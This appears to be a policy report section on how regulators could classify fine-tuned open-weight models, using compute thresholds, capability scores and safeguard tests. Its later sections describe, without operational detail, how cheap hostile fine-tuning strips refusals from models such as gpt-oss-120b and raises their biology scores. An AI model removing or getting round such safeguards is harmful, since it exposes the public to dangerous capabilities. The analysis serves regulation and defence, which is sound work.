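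Hacker and Holweg also considered treating every fine-tune as substantial unless thorough testing showed that the risks had not materially changed. They think this fits the Act's logic but would burden small companies that lack the staff or skills for such testing. A scan is meant to be cheaper. They also use it to defend the one-third fraction, since they think a fraction that high is acceptable only if someone always checks for risk as well.

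However, a scan works best for risks that someone can foresee from the data and the intended use. Hacker and Holweg justify their test partly on the grounds that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and a review on paper is unlikely to catch such changes. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no technique that can limit in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Hacker and Holweg separately recommend running the same tests on the base model and the modified one and comparing the results. That would catch more, but it is the kind of work they wanted to spare small companies.

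The test might also discourage honest answers, because the fine-tuner does the scan and becomes a provider if they find a major risk. Hacker and Holweg argue that the fine-tuner should then also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so be liable for certain harms if the model is defective. A fine-tuner who overlooks the risk takes on neither role unless a regulator or court later disagrees.

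Under one proposed rule, a modification would count as insubstantial if it worsened one risk but reduced several others that mattered more for the model's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models don't have an intended purpose. A fine-tuner could choose a purpose that made the worsened risk look unimportant, even though anyone who downloaded the model could use it for something else.

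Hacker and Holweg propose a further reform. A company that made a substantial modification would do a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while one that made a minor modification would only scan for consequences and keep records. These duties would replace a system in which a company either becomes a full provider or has no duties for the model. Companies would lose less from a finding of major risk, so they would have less reason to avoid one, but every fine-tuner would still have to do a scan.

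### Asking about safeguards

Williams and colleagues sketch a test that begins with the base model and then considers what the fine-tuner knew:

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the fine-tuner has no duties.
2. Did the fine-tuner intentionally or knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way? If so, they have duties.
3. If not, did they have other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, they also have duties.

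For the third question, regulators could list warning signs, with a substantial amount of new compute as only one of them. Others might include an explicit warning from the base-model provider or a large improvement on tasks relevant to high-risk fields.

A fine-tuner covered by the test would have to register with the authority and describe the base model, the changes and the planned use. They would also have to show that the changes don't raise risk to an unacceptable level, or that they have taken effective measures against that risk. They could do this by showing that the provider's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, still holds. Similarly, aviation regulators require someone who modifies a certified aircraft to test the change and its effect on the original design, but not to recertify the whole aircraft unless the redesign is extensive.

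The best argument for this test is that it covers people who deliberately remove safeguards, however little compute they use, and leaves most other fine-tuners alone. But people who deliberately remove safeguards are also the least likely to register. The test may also miss accidental damage. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuners can weaken safeguards without realising it, and a fine-tuner who does so has not acted knowingly and may have no reason to suspect a problem.

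Because of the first question, a company could also take an unregulated model from below the threshold to well past 10^26 FLOP without any duties under this test. Williams and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want the duties to reinforce existing regulation rather than extend it to new models. They don't recommend using the test yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and duties for base-model providers, and regulate fine-tuners directly only if enough harm still came from modified models.

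### Measuring changes in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues examine how a regulator could measure whether a modified model behaves differently enough to count as new. The European Commission (2025) says the collection containing their study informed its guidelines, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

Their preferred method gives each model a score in four broad domains, one of which is logical reasoning. The scores come from a companion report by the same team, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. Burden and colleagues suggest a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels, in which each test question has a label for how demanding it is, so that a score reflects the level of difficulty a model can handle. The regulator then adds up the differences between the two models, ignoring their signs:

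distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Under one rule, a derivative would count as a new model if the distance between its scores and the base model's exceeded a set threshold. Suppose the base model scores 4, 4, 3 and 3 in four domains, and the derivative scores 5, 4, 3 and 2. The distance is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1, or 2.

This formula helps when several companies modify a model in turn. As long as the companies all move any given score in the same direction, the distances for the separate steps add up to the distance from the original model. A regulator could therefore notice gradual change by comparing the latest version with the original.

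But the formula treats a loss of ability like a gain, so a company that made a model worse at everything except customer service might be counted as having created a new model and take on a provider's duties for it. The method can also miss changes in risk. Fine-tuning that makes a model willing to answer dangerous questions could leave all four scores unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this for future work.

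They also describe a way to compare two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. If both are right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.9, the similarity is about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

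This measure can detect narrow changes that the capability scores miss, if the regulator chooses suitable questions. However, the main version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model can score zero similarity to an exact copy of itself. For example, if a model always gives the right answer a probability of 80 per cent and divides the rest equally among three wrong answers, its observed agreement with the copy is 0.8² + 3 × 0.067², or about 0.65. This equals the agreement expected by chance, so the similarity is zero. A fixed cut-off could therefore classify an unmodified copy as a new model. Counting only each model's chosen answer would solve this, but that version is worse at predicting how changes affect a model in use. A regulator could instead compare the derivative's score with the base model's score against itself.

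Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure, because they regard that as a policy choice that needs more data. They also propose studying whether measures that are easier to calculate, such as the amount of fine-tuning compute or data, predict changes in behaviour. Such a study could provide the evidence that the one-third and 15 per cent triggers lack.

### What a small fine-tuner would have to measure

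The table shows what a two-person company would have to find out under each proposal if it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens, which would cost about $170 in chip time.

| Proposal | What the company must establish | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent trigger | New tokens as a share of the original tokens | The base model's token count or compute |
| AI business filter | Whether its AI development business is "substantial" | A definition |
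| Revenue floor | Its annual revenue | Nothing |
| Compute and consequence scanning | The compute ratio, and whom the change could harm | The base model's compute and known weaknesses |
| Williams and colleagues' questions | Whether it knowingly altered safeguards or has reason to suspect a new risk | The base model's legal status, any warnings and the safety case |
| Capability scores | The derivative's score in four domains | The base model's scores and a threshold |
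| Answer similarity | The derivative's answers, ideally with probabilities | The base model's answers and a cut-off |

The first calculation takes a minute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the company's fine-tuning compute is below the 15 per cent trigger by a factor of more than 20,000. A consequence scan might take a few days of staff time, which would probably cost more than the training.

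Testing behaviour takes compute as well as time. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so testing the model on 300 million tokens would use as much compute as the fine-tuning did. The base-model provider or a regulator could publish the original model's results once, but each fine-tuner would still have to test its own version. Those tests could happen only after training, so a fine-tuner couldn't know before starting whether the law would apply.

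## How many fine-tuners and filings each rule would produce

Paperwork that costs more than the training is a minor problem if only a dozen companies a year have to do it, but a serious one if thousands do. Critics of cumulative counting usually assume thousands, and whether they are right depends mostly on the threshold. Nearly every current open-weight language model is above 10^23 FLOP, only a handful are above 10^25, and possibly none is above 10^26.

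### Open-weight models above each threshold

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of major models, listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. Most are private. Developers have published the weights of at least four, although Mistral released Mistral Large 2 only for research use. A later Epoch AI table includes several open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, and those with compute estimates are all below 10^25 FLOP.

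| Open-weight model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (low precision) | Above 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3% below 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
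| Qwen3-235B-A22B (July 2025) | 4.8 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |

Newer open models have improved without needing more compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores far higher than 2024 models on Epoch AI's capability index but took about a quarter as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. This is partly because recent developers favour mixture-of-experts designs, which need fewer operations per token.

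Far more models are above 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 2.4 trillion tokens would have been enough to pass the threshold. With 36 trillion tokens, the amount in one of the European Commission's examples, a model needs only about 460 million parameters to pass it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models above 10^23 FLOP at 324 or more in May 2025, including private ones. That count excludes fine-tuned versions because there may be so many and they are hard to track.

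At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the only candidate on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. When xAI published the weights of Grok 2, Elon Musk said that Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. TechBriefly (2026) reported that he repeated the promise in February 2026, but it is unclear whether xAI has kept it. Without Grok 3's weights, a fine-tuner would have to start from a model like Llama 3.1 405B and add 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26, which would cost about $43 million in chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices.

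### What the derivative counts measure

Most published derivatives are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model. In August 2026 it counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), and The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out the difference. Hugging Face and Alibaba may be counting different things. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, for example, gives 113,000 models built on Qwen in mid-2025 but over 200,000 repositories (the pages that hold uploaded models) tagged with its name.

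The same August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 82,506 derivatives for Google's models. It also says that Qwen has 4.7 times as many as Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama.

A dataset on Hugging Face has somewhat lower totals and divides derivatives by type. An adapter contains only the small set of weights someone trained on top of a frozen model. A quantised copy stores the original weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and making one usually involves no new training.

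| Base models from | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Quantised copies | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28,908 | 94,320 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| Google | 32,433 | 38,865 | 3,187 | 218 | 74,703 |
| Meta | 21,056 | 13,225 | 3,597 | 940 | 38,818 |

Only 7 per cent of Qwen's derivatives in this dataset are repackaged copies, but the proportion varies a lot between families. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on the site. In one family it describes, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, 13 of the 18 models made directly from the base were quantised copies.

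A better reason for caution is that hardly anyone uses most uploads. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6 per cent of the 2.96 million model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5 per cent of all the repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Many are presumably abandoned tests or multiple saved versions from a single run. Some are spam. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and still attributed a jump in the data for June 2024 mostly to spam.

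The counts also miss many derivatives. Hugging Face identifies each model's base from a tag that the uploader can leave out. Someone who fine-tunes another user's copy of Qwen may name the copy as the base instead of Qwen. Unsloth, a community account that publishes copies of other people's models ready for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives in the August report. Above all, a company that fine-tunes a model for its own product has no reason to upload it, so the Airbnb model in Curl's example would not appear in these figures.

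None of the sources counts people or companies. A model's identifier on Hugging Face contains an account name, but an account can belong to a student, a company or a research group, and one person can run several accounts.

### Testing the claim about cumulative counting

This estimate covers a year of new Qwen derivatives under cumulative counting at 10^23 FLOP. No law currently counts fine-tuners this way, but the claim of thousands is most likely to be true in this case.

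| Step | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Qwen derivatives per year | 180–210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, as Constellation Research reports; midpoint used | 71,000 |
| Remove quantised copies and "other" | Fine-tunes and adapters are 92% of the Qwen total above | 65,000 |
| Remove those with a base below 10^23 FLOP | Assumption: 80% have a base above it | 52,000 |
| Convert uploads to people and companies | Assumption: three uploads each per year | 17,000 |

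The last two steps are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were off by a fairly large amount. If each uploader published 20 derivatives a year instead of three, there would still be about 2,600 uploaders. Other model families would add to the total, since Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share of new derivatives at 69 per cent in February 2026.

Counting only models that people use would reduce the numbers more. If 14.4 per cent of the 52,000 uploads reached 200 downloads, as in the site-wide figures, 7,500 would remain, from about 2,500 uploaders. Assuming 20 uploads each as well would leave fewer than 400 uploaders. But there is no obvious reason for a law to ignore a model because few people have downloaded it, especially on the day of its release. The AI Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which would exclude some hobbyists, but these figures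 don't show how many.

At 10^25 FLOP the claim looks wrong. Meta's models in the Hugging Face dataset average 476 fine-tunes and adapters each, but small models pull that average up. Models below 10 billion parameters also account for about three quarters of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, takes 810 gigabytes to store at two bytes per parameter, which is more than ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold, and full fine-tuning needs several times as much.

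Suppose each of the four open-weight models above 10^25 has 25 to 250 fine-tunes and adapters. That makes 100 to 1,000 in total, mostly published over about two years, or 50 to 500 a year. If each uploader publishes three, that is roughly 17 to 170 people and companies a year. This is a guess based on Meta's average, and the lower half of the range seems more likely because these models are old as well as large.

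A single release could make the estimate out of date. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 10^25 FLOP instead of 9.7 × 10^24, every derivative of it would be over the threshold. Its size might limit the number of derivatives, but hosted training services now let companies fine-tune very large models without owning the chips.

At 10^26 FLOP, the estimate is zero unless someone has published the weights of a model above the threshold. The complaint that California's cumulative counting catches thousands of fine-tuners is therefore about the future. If xAI publishes Grok 3, any hobbyist who fine-tunes it will immediately exceed 10^26 FLOP under cumulative counting. A licence like Grok 2's, which forbids using the model to train other large models, might discourage some companies from fine-tuning it.

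### Cursor's models under each rule

The European Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications might meet its one-third criterion. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and, in May 2026, Composer 2.5, which are both built on Kimi K2.5 and appear to meet the criterion easily. Moonshot, which made Kimi K2.5, confirmed that Composer 2 uses the model in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and referred to Cursor's "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training".

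Cursor has published proportions of training compute for its models, but not totals. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Kimi K2.5, the base model, can be used to convert these proportions into totals. The base model accounts for a quarter of the compute for Composer 2, according to Robinson, and 15 per cent for Composer 2.5, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
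|---|---|---|
| Base model's compute (B) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| New compute (N) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Total (B + N) | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| N / B | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| New compute at Heim and Koessler's prices | $12 million | $23 million |

At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, all three rules cover both models, even though the base model is well below the threshold, and at 10^26 none of the rules covers either model. The choice of rule therefore makes no difference here, although it matters a lot for small fine-tunes of large models.

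There is some reason to doubt these figures. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* reports 32 billion active parameters for Kimi K2.5. By the formula 6 × P × D, 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would train it on about 90 trillion tokens, three times as many as Epoch AI's estimate implies for the base model. It is hard to believe that Cursor had that many tokens of mostly code, which counts against The Decoder's wording, under which Robinson's quarter referred to pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning is a more plausible use of so much compute, because the model generates its own attempts.

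Cursor may also have compared chip time instead of operations. Chips usually run much further below their peak speed when generating text than in ordinary training, so comparing chip-hours would overstate the FLOP. If Cursor's chips did a third as many operations per hour as Moonshot's, the ratio for Composer 2 would be 1 instead of 3. The new compute would then be 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total 1.16 × 10^25. The cumulative rule and the one-third trigger would still cover the model at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the incremental rule would not.

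The Commission's trigger leaves the most room for error. It is a third of Kimi K2.5's compute, or 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so Composer 2 would exceed it even if Cursor's figure were eight times too high. It is unsettled whether attempts generated during reinforcement learning count, but excluding them would change the result only if they took about 89 per cent or more of the new compute.

If the figures are roughly right and Cursor supplies the models in the EU, it is presumably the provider of two general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its best counterargument would be that the models are not general-purpose, since the technical report describes a model that specialises "entirely on coding ability". It is unclear whether Cursor has made that argument or notified the Commission.

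Two products from one company are consistent with the Commission's word "few", but they weaken the assumption that the criterion is mostly theoretical. They also suggest that other cases may be found among well-funded companies that sell a specialised product and do a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Counts under the other rules

Reaching the one-third trigger on a smaller model takes relatively little money but a lot of data. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That costs around $150,000 in chip time, which many start-ups could afford, but ordinary training would also require 5 trillion tokens, which few of them have.

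*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) provides the best evidence on how common long further training is. It attributes 16 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to models made by continued pretraining and 21 per cent to ordinary fine-tunes. Continued pretraining is therefore not rare, at least among popular models. But the term covers anything from a few billion tokens to trillions, and download shares don't measure how many developers do it. Most of these models are probably far below the one-third threshold.

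The table compares the rules, and its 10^23 column covers a year of Qwen derivatives. In that column, the one-third row is based on between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of the 52,000 uploads passing the trigger. The incremental row is based on a rate ten times as high, because adding 10^23 FLOP costs only $70,000 and takes about 520 billion tokens on a model with 32 billion active parameters. Both rates are guesses, not based on any survey.

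| Rule | 10^23 (Qwen only) | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | About 52,000 a year | 50–500 a year, plus Composer 2 and 2.5 | None known |
| Incremental | 50–500 a year | Composer 2 and 2.5 | None known |
| One-third trigger | 5–50 a year | Composer 2 and 2.5 | None known |

Even if these estimates are off by a factor of ten, cumulative counting at 10^23 would cover far more derivatives than incremental counting or the one-third trigger. At 10^25, cumulative counting would cover perhaps a few hundred derivatives a year, while the other two rules would cover a few. The 10^25 estimates for those two rules are probably too low, because companies seldom publish compute shares and Cursor released Composer 2 without naming its base model.

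### Filings and staff time

Not every regulated model produces a filing. Under the AI Act, only providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, and other providers don't routinely send reports to the AI Office. In California, small developers report to the state only after a critical safety incident.

Regulators' workload depends mostly on the upper tier. Suppose the AI Office spent ten working days on each notification and each staff member works 220 days a year. If the Commission had adopted cumulative counting for all derivatives at 10^25 FLOP, 50 to 500 notifications would have taken about 2 to 23 full-time staff. Under the one-third trigger, the two known cases would take 20 working days. Even the high figure is possible for a regulator, but those staff would spend their time on near-identical copies of models that the original providers already have to assess.

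Fine-tuners would have to do much more of the work. If testing, risk assessment and security took one person six months for each model, which is probably an underestimate for a model of this size, 50 to 500 models would take 25 to 250 person-years. At 10^23, many more models would be covered, though each would carry lighter duties. Spending two days on a copyright policy and a data summary for each of 52,000 uploads would take about 470 person-years, for Qwen alone. Many fine-tuners would reuse a template, which would save time but make the summaries less informative. Laufer and colleagues find that documentation on Hugging Face already tends to get shorter from one generation of models to the next and to include more automatically generated text.

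The increase in California would come from the quarterly summaries of internal risks that large frontier developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. If an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations were released and courts counted its compute toward every derivative, each company that fine-tuned it and had over $500 million in revenue would have to send four summaries a year. A hundred such companies would send 400 a year, mostly about products like customer-service tools.

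A regulator also has to find the people who don't file. Screening a year of new Qwen derivatives at five minutes each would take one person about three and a half years. The results would be poor because the standard metadata Laufer and colleagues describe includes downloads, licence and base model but not training compute. A third of the models in their data also had no model card, which would leave an official with little information besides the account name.

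Screening Hugging Face would also miss Cursor's Composer models, whose weights are private. Most of the derivatives that are easiest to count are small, while those that would pass a one-third or incremental test are likely to be inside companies' products. To find them, a regulator would need the power to request records from those companies or their suppliers. Cursor's suppliers include Fireworks. According to Moonshot, Cursor used Fireworks' hosted platform to access Kimi K2.5 for reinforcement learning.

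### When nobody knows the base model's compute

Cumulative counting and the one-third trigger both require a figure for B. Of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, including private ones, Epoch AI had compute values for only 44. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but providers tend to withhold the amount of training data. Epoch AI's later table has no compute estimate for GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6, Kimi K2.7 Code or Gemma 4 31B, all open-weight models from 2026.

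Without the token count, an outsider can try to infer compute from test scores. Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator who relied on it would have wrongly put the model, and every derivative of it, above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025, Epoch AI thought 22 other models were below that threshold but could not rule out that they were above it.

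How much the missing figure, B, matters depends on the rule. Incremental counting doesn't use it. Under the one-third trigger, an ordinary fine-tuner can be badly wrong about B without changing the result. Someone who thinks they added 1 per cent of the base model's compute would still be below a third if the base had taken only a thirtieth of what they thought. Only companies that do heavy training need an accurate figure, and they have the staff to work it out or a commercial relationship with the base model's developer that lets them ask for it.

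Under cumulative counting, the error affects everyone who fine-tunes a base model near the threshold, however little they do. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows gives a range of 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who fine-tuned it for an afternoon couldn't tell whether the law applied, even from their own records. A regulator that knew the figure could solve most of this problem by publishing a list of the open-weight models above each threshold, so that fine-tuners wouldn't each have to make the same estimate.

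## Whether compute separates risky modifications from harmless ones

The main objection to incremental counting is that the modifications most likely to cause harm use too little compute to reach the threshold. If so, a rule could be easy to administer and produce very few filings but still cover the wrong models.

How far the criticism holds depends on what the fine-tuning changes. Further training can improve a model at most tasks, improve it in one dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or weaken the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. These changes need very different amounts of compute.

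### Added general capability

Compute ought to track broad improvement better than any other change. The 5- to 20-fold gains from post-training that Heim and Koessler cite date from 2023 and apply to an earlier generation of models. Many developers now do much of this post-training before release, which leaves fine-tuners less to gain from small amounts of compute.

Measurements on recent models are scarce. Some of the best evidence comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the researchers trained it further to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good software and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. They expected little general improvement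 because the model had already had extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks.

Their hacking results fit that expectation. They trained the model on 264 practice challenges, in which it had to find hidden text by breaking into a system or decoding a file. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, it completed no attack without hints from the researchers. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, and more hacking training didn't fix these problems.

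However, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few examples, together with repeated reasoning, took a model well beyond its advertised abilities. They add that researchers poorly understand such hidden abilities in open-weight models.

The two results are compatible if a small amount of compute produces large gains mainly in models whose original developer had not already made those gains. A little reasoning training may greatly improve a base model that has had none but barely improve gpt-oss-120b. A compute trigger would then work reasonably well for thoroughly trained base models but miss some large improvements to less thoroughly trained ones.

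### Added skill in one dangerous field

Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b to do biology tasks and to use a web browser better. Its scores rose substantially on many biological tests. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the expert baseline of 20 per cent. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the modified version averaged about the same as OpenAI's o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

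Most of the gain came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that fine-tuning can teach dangerous biology. It also tested a model from 2025, and the researchers list several reasons a determined attacker might achieve more. For example, their training data was fairly small, and they didn't try restoring the biology texts OpenAI filtered out of the original training.

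The budget they imagined is large for a fine-tuner but modest by the standards of compute thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 million buys about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the base model's compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the attacker would have added 29 per cent. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the three rules would start to apply at these costs:

- the one-third trigger at about $1.1 million;
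- cumulative counting at about $3.6 million;
- incremental counting at about $7 million.

These figures make the rules look more effective than they are, because reinforcement learning usually performs fewer operations per dollar than ordinary training. Under the European guidelines, an attacker who spent $2 million would become only an ordinary provider, with no duty to assess what the modified model could do.

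A much smaller experiment shows that the new compute alone can be a poor guide to a modification's risk. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models given protections after pre-training, and they performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

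Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D, or roughly $9 of chip time. This compute is 8,000 times below even the 10^23 threshold. Yet the effect of the fine-tuning depended heavily on the base model's pre-training data, which B and N don't measure. Two base models could have the same compute and receive the same fine-tuning, and only one become more dangerous.

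Filtering doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or through a search tool, which takes no training compute.

Compute may not be an attacker's main obstacle. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining data would hinder attackers. If data is the main obstacle, a FLOP threshold is based on the wrong input.

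### Loss of safeguards

The objection to incremental counting is strongest for modifications that remove safeguards. Financial Times testing in May 2026 found that people could remove the safeguards on open models quickly and cheaply. In OpenAI's experiment, a version of gpt-oss-120b refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its scores on general tests, including one of graduate-level science questions.

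Defences against hostile fine-tuning don't raise its price by much. Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best last several hundred when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence. Even an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, while reaching 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000.

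Pacchiardi and colleagues give a general reason for this difference in compute: adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. A trigger set high enough to exclude ordinary fine-tuning will therefore also exclude most modifications that remove skills or knowledge.

People also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened a model's safeguards. A fine-tuner who wanted a better customer-service model could therefore publish a less safe one without knowing it, and the compute records would be the same whether or not the safeguards had weakened.

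The amount of compute a modifier uses also doesn't indicate how many people the change affects. As Tse and colleagues point out, someone with few skills doesn't have to alter a model, because a more capable group can do it once and publish the result. Casper puts the number of open models with deliberately removed safeguards at about 7,000 in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.

The base model's compute is more informative here than the fine-tuner's. Removing safeguards exposes little dangerous capability in a weak model but may expose a great deal in a strong one. Tse and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with and without its safeguards widened with model size. This is a good reason to examine large base models closely, but it doesn't help in choosing which derivatives to examine, since all derivatives of one base model inherit the same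 B.

### How the rules treat cheap modifications

When a modification adds almost no compute, the incremental and relative rules never apply, and the result under cumulative counting depends only on the base model's compute.

| Rule | Cheap harmless change | Cheap harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental counting or relative trigger | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cumulative counting | Covered only if the base model is above the threshold | Covered only if the base model is above the threshold |

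The two cells in each row are identical because none of the formulas depends on what the fine-tuning did. Lowering the fraction from a third to 15 per cent, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose on the basis of scaling laws, doesn't change this. A $170 modification of Llama 3.1 405B uses far less compute than either fraction, whether it teaches the model to summarise clinical notes or removes its safeguards.

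So the criticism of incremental counting is correct, but it supports cumulative counting less than critics suggest. Cumulative counting catches the harmful derivative of Llama 3.1 405B only by catching every other derivative too. The Hugging Face dataset in the previous section lists about 248,000 derivatives of models from Qwen, Google and Meta. Even if all 7,000 models in Casper's count descended from those three families, they would make up less than 3 per cent of the total. This comparison is rough, and the true share of derivatives with weakened safeguards could be higher because the count leaves out accidental damage and private models. But a regulator would still have to find the weakened derivatives by some means other than compute.

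The one advantage of wide coverage is that it gives the regulator legal grounds to act once someone finds a harmful derivative. The safeguards test that Williams and colleagues sketch would provide those grounds more directly.

Cumulative counting can miss harmful modifications when the base model is below the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, so anyone could remove its safeguards without passing that threshold under any of the three rules. Cumulative counting would therefore cover harmless derivatives of Llama 3.1 405B but not harmful derivatives of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more capable.

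### Whether developers test modified versions before release

Supporters of incremental counting usually reply that the base-model provider's risk assessment already covers modifications that use little compute. This is true only if providers test modified versions of their models before release.

The gpt-oss experiment shows that a provider can do this. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests on the maliciously fine-tuned versions and concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. For biology, that level means the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

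This example is limited evidence. OpenAI evaluated its own model, although SecureBio helped with some of the tests. It also compared the modified gpt-oss with unmodified versions of other open-weight models, which probably understated what those models could do and makes the comparison hard to interpret. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level of capability even if each one looks like a small step beyond the last.

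Few other developers have reported such tests. Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that had released a foundation model in 2025, chose the ten whose models had the most Hugging Face downloads in October, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model family. Six reported some filtering or selection of data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberately modified versions, and none of the ten mentioned training meant to resist tampering. Developers may run tests without publishing them, and the review doesn't cover models released in 2026. Still, a regulator who assumed in late 2025 that providers had dealt with modifications that take little compute would have had public evidence for only one of these ten families.

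Some developers now say they should do more. Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the nine models without reported tests, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. Under the framework, developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, and must test it under hostile fine-tuning before release. By this standard, a developer should publish weights without restriction only if the risk from maliciously modified versions is also acceptable.

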